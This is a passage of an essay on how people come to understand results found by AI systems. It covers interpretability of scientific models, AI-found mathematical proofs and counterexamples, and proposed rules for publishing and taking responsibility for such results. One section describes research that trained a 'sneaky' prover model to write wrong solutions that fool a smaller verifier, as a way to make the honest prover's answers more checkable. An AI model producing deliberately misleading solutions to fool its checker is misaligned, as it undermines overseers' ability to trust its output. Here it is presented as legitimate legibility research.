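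Miles Cranmer and colleagues used a similar method in 2020 on a problem whose answer they did not know. They trained a network on a simulation to predict the density of dark matter at a given place from the clumps of matter around it, and then extracted a formula from the network. On the kind of data both had been fitted to, the formula was less accurate than the network, with an average error of 0.081 compared with 0.063. On denser regions that neither had been fitted to, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's only to 0.089.

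The formula's good results on unfamiliar cases are some evidence that it captures a real regularity, at least in the simulation. Physicists can also read it, work with it and see what it implies if one quantity doubles. But they still can't say why it holds, just as no one could explain Kepler's ellipses until Newton. Explaining the formula would require deriving it from the physics of dark matter.

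### Looking inside biological models

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity directly. In *InterPLM*, Elana Simon and James Zou examined ESM-2, a model trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites, compared with at most 46 individual neurons.

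The method confirms that the model has learned a good deal of real biology, but it works by comparing features with what biologists already know. A feature that matches nothing they know might be a discovery or a quirk of the training data, and its activity alone doesn't show which. Karvonen and colleagues' finding about language models is another reason for caution, because their tools often described the right feature without showing what it caused.

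In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente reported on a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They reported that the model relied heavily on fragment length, which researchers had not previously used as a sign of the disease. A much simpler classifier based on this finding generalized better to a separate group of patients than earlier markers did.

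This finding explains what the model was responding to, and the second group of patients suggests that the pattern is not limited to one dataset. But it doesn't explain why people with Alzheimer's would have fragments of different lengths. How a laboratory handles blood can also change the fragments, so researchers would have to process samples from patients and healthy people in exactly the same way to rule that out. Interpretability has given them a specific hypothesis to test, which they did not have when they knew only that the model worked.

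### A counterexample explained in days

An explanation in mathematics is easier to check, because anyone with the skill can work through it. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn several numbers into several others. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone locally, meaning that nearby inputs always have different outputs. The conjecture was that the map can then be undone everywhere.

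On 19 July 2026 Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof, posted a counterexample on X. He had found it with Anthropic's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. It takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and produces three others:

*a* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*b* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*c* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

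The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this in a few minutes, but Tao (2026) writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it still looks like a "massive miracle". The determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, and they all cancel, even though three general polynomials of this degree have only 360 coefficients in total to adjust.

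Two days after the announcement, Tao wrote his account to reduce the number of miracles. By then someone had already explained the example geometrically on X, and David Speyer wrote up a geometric explanation on 23 July. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) summarises Speyer's explanation by saying that the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve in the plane.

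The same idea can be put in terms of a cubic equation. For any input where *x* is not zero, let *t* = *y* + 1/*x*. Some algebra then shows that *t* is a solution of

*ct*³ − 2*t*² + *bt* − 2*a* = 0

and that *x* is 2 divided by the slope of the cubic at *t*. If *c* is held fixed, each value of *t* gives a straight line in the plane whose coordinates are *a* and *b*, and these lines are all tangent to one curve.

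We find the inputs that lead to a given output by solving the cubic. Each solution where the slope isn't zero gives exactly one input. A cubic usually has three solutions, so most outputs come from three inputs and the map as a whole can't be undone. It can be undone locally because a small change in *a*, *b* and *c* moves each solution only slightly. This holds even near outputs where two solutions merge. The slope is zero where they merge, so as the solutions approach each other, *x* grows without limit and the two inputs go to infinity without meeting.

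Mathematicians kept finding new uses and explanations. On 20 July Gallagher published a family of counterexamples in which most outputs come from a chosen number of inputs, which can be any number from three up. Gao, with help from Claude Fable 5, later worked out explicit examples in four and five dimensions. In September van den Essen (2026), who had written a standard book on the subject 25 years earlier, gave a simpler way to reach a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen (2026), in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explained which products of variables appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them.

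### Four specialists and a proof about quantum computers

The Jacobian counterexample fits on three lines, so people could easily experiment with it. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture needed a proof of about 60 pages. It concerns a polynomial of degree *d* whose variables are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the value when someone flips that bit. For example, in

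0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

flipping *x*₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. No other bit has an influence above 0.02. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if the polynomial varies at all, some bit has a reasonably large influence, however many bits there are.

They cared about this because such a polynomial describes the probability that a quantum computer answers yes after reading its input a limited number of times. If there is always an influential bit, an ordinary computer can read it, find the most influential bit in what remains, and continue until it can predict the quantum computer's answer. In that case, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer on most random inputs.

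The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day and that Lean then checked it. PSI told Aaronson several weeks before the announcement on 6 November, and he put the company in touch with Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan. Their explanation, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), is dated 10 November, so it took them a few weeks at most to write.

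They were unusually well prepared. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), they had settled a special case themselves in August. The proof also extends ideas that specialists already knew. One is the fractional certificate, which gives a weight to each bit of a particular input. For any other input, the weights of the bits where the two inputs differ must add up to at least the difference between the function's values on those inputs. A certificate is measured by the sum of its weights.

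Earlier researchers had shown that a polynomial of degree *d* always has certificates of size at most a constant times *d*². The new proof shows that if the certificates are small, some bit must be influential. Roughly, the certificates for an input with the answer yes and an input with the answer no must both put weight on bits where the inputs differ. If all the certificates are small, this shared weight can't be spread thinly over a huge number of bits. The hard part is showing that flipping one of those bits often changes the answer, and Blanc and colleagues trace that step back to a fact about determinants.

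Besides checking the steps, they give a good answer to a "what if" question by explaining why the argument needs a bound based on the average cost of certificates and would fail with one based on the maximum. The proof turns the polynomial into a yes-or-no function according to whether its value is above some threshold, and certificates for inputs close to the threshold have a very high cost. A few such inputs make the maximum too high for the argument to work but leave the average low enough. They also describe a counterexample to an earlier plan for proving the conjecture.

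Blanc and colleagues gave up some strength for clarity. The final version of the AI system's proof guarantees a bit whose influence is at least a constant times *V*^(5/2)/*d*⁶, where *V* is the polynomial's variance. Their proof guarantees only *V*⁸/*d*¹², which has the same exponents as the system's first complete proof. The later improvements made the theorem stronger, but people could understand why it is true without them.

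One step of the proof shows that a certain way of pairing up inputs must exist, because a determinant isn't zero, but it doesn't construct the pairing. Turturean says a direct construction would be interesting. Unlike the four specialists, Aaronson (2026) had not yet understood the proof, as he wrote on 8 November in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. He believed it because of the Lean check and because other experts had understood it.

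### Is reading an explanation enough?

Specialists understood these results quickly, partly because the arguments were short and the right people dropped other work to study them. They can't do that for every result, and Aaronson wondered when, if ever, people would have time to understand them all. The Riemann proof, with its millions of lines of code, was far harder to understand.

Authors can make a correct answer easier to understand. In August 2026 four mathematicians used AI to disprove the HRT conjecture, which held that a finite number of copies of a fading signal, each shifted in time and pitch, can never cancel out. Their counterexample uses 12 copies. In *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, Tao (2026) praised them for writing the final arguments by hand and including a readable overview and a discussion of earlier work. Their write-up let him see how close the counterexample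 comes to cases where the conjecture is true. Cancellation is impossible if all the shifts lie on a regular grid, and all but one of the counterexample's shifts do.

Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, doubts that digestion is a good substitute for writing proofs. He thinks people build the understanding they need for later work by writing up an argument themselves. He also objects that Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample itself reported ideas from AI, as Tao disclosed. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who may win a game but only by relaying moves.

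Weinreich is probably right that people learn more from writing than from reading, and the experiments with students and programmers give his view some support. But the comparison with the novice, who couldn't choose a single move alone, fails for a reader who can use the explanation. Someone who has followed the cubic can work out how many inputs lead to (0, 0, 2), which the original example doesn't show. The equation becomes 2*t*³ − 2*t*² = 0. Its solutions are *t* = 0, where the slope is zero, and *t* = 1, where it isn't, so the only input is (1, 0, 0). Whether a person or a machine first thought of the cubic makes little difference to this ability.

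### Training models to write checkable answers

If people find it hard to explain a model's answer afterwards, developers could train models to give clearer answers. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with maths problems for schoolchildren in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct.

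The prover had two roles. Training rewarded it for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The researchers then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. As the verifier became harder to fool, the helpful prover had to write solutions that a weaker reader could follow.

Human checkers with little time also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, its solutions became harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

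Training for checkable solutions improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone, a gap the researchers called a legibility tax. The method also needed problems with known answers, so it can't be applied directly to open questions.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid the legibility tax by leaving the original model unchanged and training a second one to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. This makes sense for mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. It would be risky for a diagnosis, because the rewritten reasons might be easy to follow but unrelated to why the first model gave its answer.

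Other developers have used verifiers mainly to make proofs more rigorous. The Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, by training one model to find flaws in written proofs and using that model's scores to train another to write proofs. The system scored 118 out of 120 on problems from the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students.

An answer can be checkable without being understood. Lean code is as checkable as a proof can be, but being in Lean did not make the Riemann proof any easier to understand. A verifier can check a solution line by line without the main idea, so training against it does little to reward a model for stating one. Developers could instead reward explanations that help people answer new questions, but they would have to test a great many people or find an AI substitute that predicts human results much better than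 current ones do.

### Truths without a short explanation

Perhaps some answers can't be explained in a way people could understand. Mathematicians asked whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved by computer that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. Their proof took up 200 terabytes. Nobody knows why the limit falls there, and there may be no reason beyond the individual cases the computer checked.

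A simple counting argument suggests that many facts are like this. Among strings of 1,000 zeros and ones, fewer than one in a thousand can be described by a program more than 10 digits shorter than the string, because there are too few programs that short. But scientists usually choose questions where they have some reason to expect a pattern, so the argument can't be used to estimate how often they will fail to find one.

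The length of a known proof doesn't show whether people can understand a result, either. The pigeonhole principle says that *n* + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that every proof of it in resolution, a simple system of logic on which many automated provers rely, becomes exponentially long as *n* grows. A child can see why the principle is true in a few seconds by counting, which resolution has no efficient way to express.

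Anyone who claims that a result has no short explanation must argue for that particular result and specify which concepts an explanation may use. This is difficult because a new concept may shorten an argument that looked impossible to shorten. On 19 July 2026 the Jacobian counterexample seemed to depend on 1,329 separate cancellations, and four days later Speyer explained it with the tangent lines of a curve. The four-colour theorem has gone fifty years without a proof that avoids a long list of cases. That is some evidence that no such proof exists, but it is still reasonable for mathematicians to keep looking.

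## What rules would keep scientists answerable for results that AI found?

AI systems can now produce hundreds of results at once, far more than specialists have time to explain. Universities, journals and funders therefore need rules for correct results that nobody can explain yet, including rules about who is responsible for them.

In a laboratory, AI can suggest a hypothesis in seconds but can't make cells grow faster, so untested ideas can pile up. In mathematics, a computer can often do the testing too, so the backlog forms later, when people try to understand what the computer has checked. That backlog existed before modern AI. Tao points out that major proofs were already getting longer and referees were already under strain.

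### What OpenAI released in October

The mathematics papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 made that queue much longer. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers covered 372 open problems. By OpenAI's count, its model had fully solved 63% of these and special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

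The company had approached several mathematicians beforehand about joining an advisory board, and they set up an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The group asked other mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies.

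AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends two separate tracks. If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians always have. If nobody understands the result, the company should release it with a detailed record of how its model found it, and then help to pay for the work of understanding it. OpenAI followed some of this advice a week later:

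| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Published them for ten results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Reported that it had tried about 4,000 |
| Formalise the proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub and said it was exploring alternatives |
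| Fund the work of understanding, and let independent non-profits choose the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gave no sum for the workshops. On 15 October the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a joint effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the three will contribute $15 million in money and other resources. OpenAI's repository still listed 719 manuscripts then. If the whole $15 million went to those manuscripts, each would get about $21,000, which might pay a junior researcher for a few months.

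For its next release, on 26 October, OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand the results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

### A test for delegating work to AI

Heidari and Mohseni start at an earlier point, when a researcher is deciding what to hand over to AI. Heidari and Mohseni propose a test with two parts:

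- **Human understanding.** Researchers should delegate a task only if their community could still understand, defend and contest the results independently, and would keep the skills to do so.
- **Human direction.** People who answer for their decisions should judge which questions matter and what the findings mean. Institutions and affected communities decide the goals and uses of research, and researchers decide how to carry it out.

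Under the first part, the answer depends on the task. Mathematicians can have Lean check a proof they wrote, because they already understand it. A team reviewing the medical literature can let AI find and screen the papers, since most of the understanding comes from putting the findings together. But an anthropologist who lives with a community can't send a chatbot instead, because the anthropologist learns through the relationship with the people there.

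Asking an AI system for a whole proof that nobody can follow seems to fail the test. Heidari and Mohseni expect such results to appear anyway, from companies as well as from researchers, so they add four rules for findings that people have verified but do not understand:

- **Labelling.** Authors who publish a result found by AI say whether anybody can explain it.
- **Dependence.** An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so.
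- **Building understanding.** Explaining such a finding counts as research, so funders pay for it and institutions give credit for it.
- **Priority.** Researchers first explain the findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that affect what people decide to pursue.

People can use a labelled finding at once, as doctors do with a drug that has passed its trials even if no one can explain how it works. Heidari and Mohseni's urgent-need track is for cases where researchers want to skip understanding during the research itself. For example, researchers might leave both the experiments and their interpretation to AI because a faster result would save many lives. Heidari and Mohseni would allow this only if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives approve it through a democratic process,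 the researchers disclose it, and the results get priority for later explanation. Humans would still have to direct the work.

The democratic condition may be hard to meet in time. If the number of infections in an epidemic doubles every week, it grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks, and a legislature can easily take that long to debate a bill. Governments could agree on a procedure in advance, as they do for other emergency powers.

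### Who may publish, and who counts as an author

Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper attribution. He regards a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. A journal could adopt his rule without sharing that view, since it can accept that a theorem has been proved and still decline a paper that its readers can't learn from.

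Tao offers his rule as a comment on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). A working group of 16 people wrote it after a conference in the Dutch city of Leiden, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. More than 2,600 people have signed. Several of its recommendations concern who answers for a result:

- Authors disclose which automated tools and computing resources they used.
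- Only humans receive credit as authors, and they alone are responsible for the correctness of the arguments and the citations.
- Authors make an active effort to find and credit the sources that made a result possible, and say so if they can't do this satisfactorily.

Journals had already reached the same view of authorship. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations thousands of journals follow, said that chatbots should not be listed as authors because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. *Nature* and *Science* had taken a similar position a few months earlier.

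Someone who doesn't understand an AI-written proof could still follow these authorship rules by disclosing that a model wrote it, signing her name and accepting the blame if it turned out to be wrong. The rules therefore make a person responsible for a result without requiring her to be able to explain it. The working group comes closer to Tao's rule when it suggests that mathematical organisations might require a human description of the central arguments.

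The blogger profbachman argues in *The Leiden Declaration* that the Leiden group's recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values, and that mathematicians should instead develop new standards for publication, tenure and attribution. This is a fair criticism of the demand that results continue to appear in traditional peer-reviewed outlets, but a weaker one of the duty to credit sources, which matters however mathematicians publish. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which came out of a meeting of 32 mathematicians at Harvard in October, also calls for universities to change what they reward and for new publication formats that include exposition and databases.

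### One theorem and forty papers

To compare these proposals, suppose a company's AI system proves a theorem about networks. Lean verifies the proof, and an expert confirms that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Three years later, forty papers rely on the theorem, but nobody can explain why it is true. Twenty-five cite it directly. The other fifteen use results from those twenty-five, and some of their authors have never heard of the theorem.

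| Proposal | Authors | Referees and journals | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidari and Mohseni | Label the theorem as not understood, and state in all forty papers that they depend on it | Have a named human referee grasp each paper's central argument | Pay specialists to explain the theorem early, because so much depends on it |
| Tao | Learn the proof well enough to give an expert talk, or don't publish it | Judge whether the authors could give that talk | Put less weight on being first and more on explaining and refereeing |
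| Leiden Declaration | Disclose the tools, credit the sources and take responsibility | Possibly require a human account of the central argument | Consider the Declaration's values when funding joint work with companies |
| AGMAI | Release the proof with its prompts, its cost and the Lean code | Review it in the usual way once a mathematician understands it | Let the company pay and independent non-profits choose the projects |

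The dependence rule is hard to follow because researchers writing the fifteen indirect papers would not know that they rely on the theorem unless the papers they cite say so. If all forty papers were in Lean, a program could trace the connections, much as Schiller traced every result behind the Riemann proof. The statements would also go out of date as soon as someone explained the theorem, so a public registry would be a better place for them than the papers. Palomar, an existing registry of formalised proofs that Tao lists, could perhaps be extended to do this.

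A warning label is useful even on a theorem that is certainly true. Suppose one of the forty authors wants a version for networks that change over time, which the theorem doesn't cover. Someone who understood the proof could probably say whether it can be adapted, but from the label, the author would learn that there is nobody to ask. Funders would learn that an explanation might benefit forty groups of researchers. The label would matter more for a finding about a drug, because an unexplained effect might disappear in new patients and all forty papers could then be wrong together.

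### Should a correct result have to wait?

Tao's rule could keep correct and useful results from people who need them. On the day he announced the Riemann proof, Alpöge said he had not mastered much of the mathematics, so he presumably couldn't have given an expert talk on it. If he had kept the code private until he could give one, outside mathematicians such as Rubinstein and Liu couldn't have started to explain it. A strict version of the rule would therefore have delayed the understanding it is meant to protect.

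This objection is much weaker if the rule applies only to journals. That seems the most sensible reading, since Tao's discussion of publication is mainly about editors and referees. Under that reading, a company could post a proof in a repository immediately, and a journal could publish it after someone had learned to explain it. In our example, the forty later authors could cite the repository in the meantime. This arrangement is close to AGMAI's two tracks.

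Physical Superintelligence took a middle course with the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture by contacting Scott Aaronson before it announced the proof. Waiting a few more weeks for a theorem does little harm, although the delay gives the chosen specialists a head start. Extending Tao's rule to medicine would be a mistake, because patients would have died waiting for someone to explain how aspirin or lithium worked.

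Weinreich suggests another way to separate releasing a result from answering for it. He opposes any use of AI in mathematics, but if it becomes mainstream, he would replace authorship with "co-ownership". Any mathematician who showed the understanding we expect of an author could claim co-ownership of a paper, even years after it appeared, and journals would decide who qualified. The theorem in our example would start with no owners and might gain its first when someone worked through the proof. Weinreich admits this would take an immense amount of time, because explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course.

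### Testing people instead of policing their tools

If a journal required authors to interpret their data before consulting AI, it could not check that they had, because nobody can see what a researcher does alone with a chatbot. The rule would take up honest authors' time, and dishonest ones would say they had complied. Tao thinks the outcome to avoid at all costs is authors using AI secretly because they fear criticism.

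Heidari and Mohseni respond by basing their recommendations on what other people can check. They would keep rules about how work is done for courses, examinations and supervised training, where a teacher can watch. Elsewhere they would test whether people can answer for their work without AI, as universities and funders already do to some extent in job talks, grant panels and oral examinations. They recommend that doctoral students perform analyses live and criticise work they haven't seen before. Questioning people can expose a false claim to understand a result, but it usually can't expose a false account of how they produced it.

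A journal could randomly select one in ten authors who claim to understand an AI-found result and invite them to explain it live. An author who made five false claims would have about a 41% chance of being invited at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). That might be enough to discourage people who care about their reputations from making them.

Heidari and Mohseni's paper illustrates the difference between disclosing a process and showing understanding. Heidari wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI. But she reports that she took the wording of the two-part test from Claude's suggestions, with minor changes, and that Claude drafted the section containing the four rules, working from Mohseni's outline. The disclosure is unusually candid, but readers can't judge from it how well the two of them could defend the rules. Heidari also presented the paper to colleagues and revised it in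 response to their questions, which is better evidence of understanding.

Tests of competence do not show whether an author could have found a proof herself. If she asks an AI system for the proof and then studies it for three months, she may pass any examination on it. That is good for her understanding, but a hiring committee that also wants to know whether she can find proofs herself would have to test that separately, for example by watching her work on an unfamiliar problem.

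### Where the referees would come from

All of these proposals need experts' time, which is already scarce. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI openly do mechanical checks on statistics, code and references, so that human referees could concentrate on the central argument. People would still have to judge other questions, which Jiang and colleagues say include whether a formal statement matches the original problem, what the humans contributed, and whether the result is new and important.

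Sharing the work probably won't be enough. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and two referees each spend 20 hours on every paper, for a total of 40,000 hours. If AI triples the number of papers and halves the time each referee needs per paper, the total rises by half, to 60,000 hours.

Heidari and Mohseni conclude that journals will have to limit how many papers each author can submit. The US National Institutes of Health set a similar limit in 2025, allowing each lead researcher at most six grant applications a year, after finding that one had submitted more than 40 in a single round, most of them apparently written at least partly by AI. Tao suggests that journals could also use AI to screen out papers with poor verification, missing attribution or incoherent writing, as they already screen for plagiarism, but he doesn't think AI can replace human referees.

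His own rule might also save time. If three experts listened to a one-hour talk before a journal sent a paper to referees, they would spend three hours in total instead of 40, and could turn away authors who plainly didn't understand their result.

Too few people may want to do this work. Tao wants mathematicians to give more prestige to those who digest proofs, but Weinreich objects that checking large numbers of AI-written papers sounds boring. Weinreich expects companies to offer machines as referees instead. The participants in the Harvard summit acknowledge that many of their recommended changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty. They encourage mathematics departments to start changing how they review and hire now, without waiting for the rest of the field.

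### Companies that do not need a journal

Publication rules have little effect on those who don't need to publish in journals. A young mathematician may need journal papers to get a job, but OpenAI and Anthropic can announce a theorem on their own websites and have newspapers report it the same day. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this makes their recommendations insufficient. They suggest that funders support publicly governed AI models, so that science depends less on a few companies.

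Companies have at least been willing to listen. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, OpenAI expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people worried about AI's effects on these subjects, including those who signed the Leiden Declaration. But AGMAI has no power to make decisions at any company, and OpenAI has not followed all its advice. AGMAI asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outside researchers can't use. A week later, OpenAI released results from such a model and said it was important to continue these evaluations.

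Mathematicians have some leverage, because a company that wants its theorems to influence mathematics needs people to explain and use them. OpenAI's search for shepherds suggests that it knows this. Experts could agree to help only when a company releases its prompts and failures as well as its successes. This would work best if they acted together, since a company could otherwise turn to experts who set fewer conditions. Experts who accept the companies' money may also find it harder to refuse, which is a good reason for AGMAI's advice that independent institutions should distribute that money.

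### Adopted rules and untried ones

Institutions have mostly adopted the rules that are easiest to follow. Major journals accept only humans as authors, and many have guidelines on disclosing AI use. Companies have begun to fund work aimed at human understanding, but this funding is too recent to have produced much.

No journal appears to have made an expert-level talk a condition of publication. *Mathematical Discourse*, which Tao mentions, already publishes peer-reviewed videos of research talks, so it might be a natural place to try this. Co-ownership is also still only a proposal. Heidari and Mohseni proposed their labels, dependence statements and urgent-need track only a few weeks ago, and no field seems to have used them yet, so we don't know how many authors would admit on a paper's first page that they can't explain their own result.
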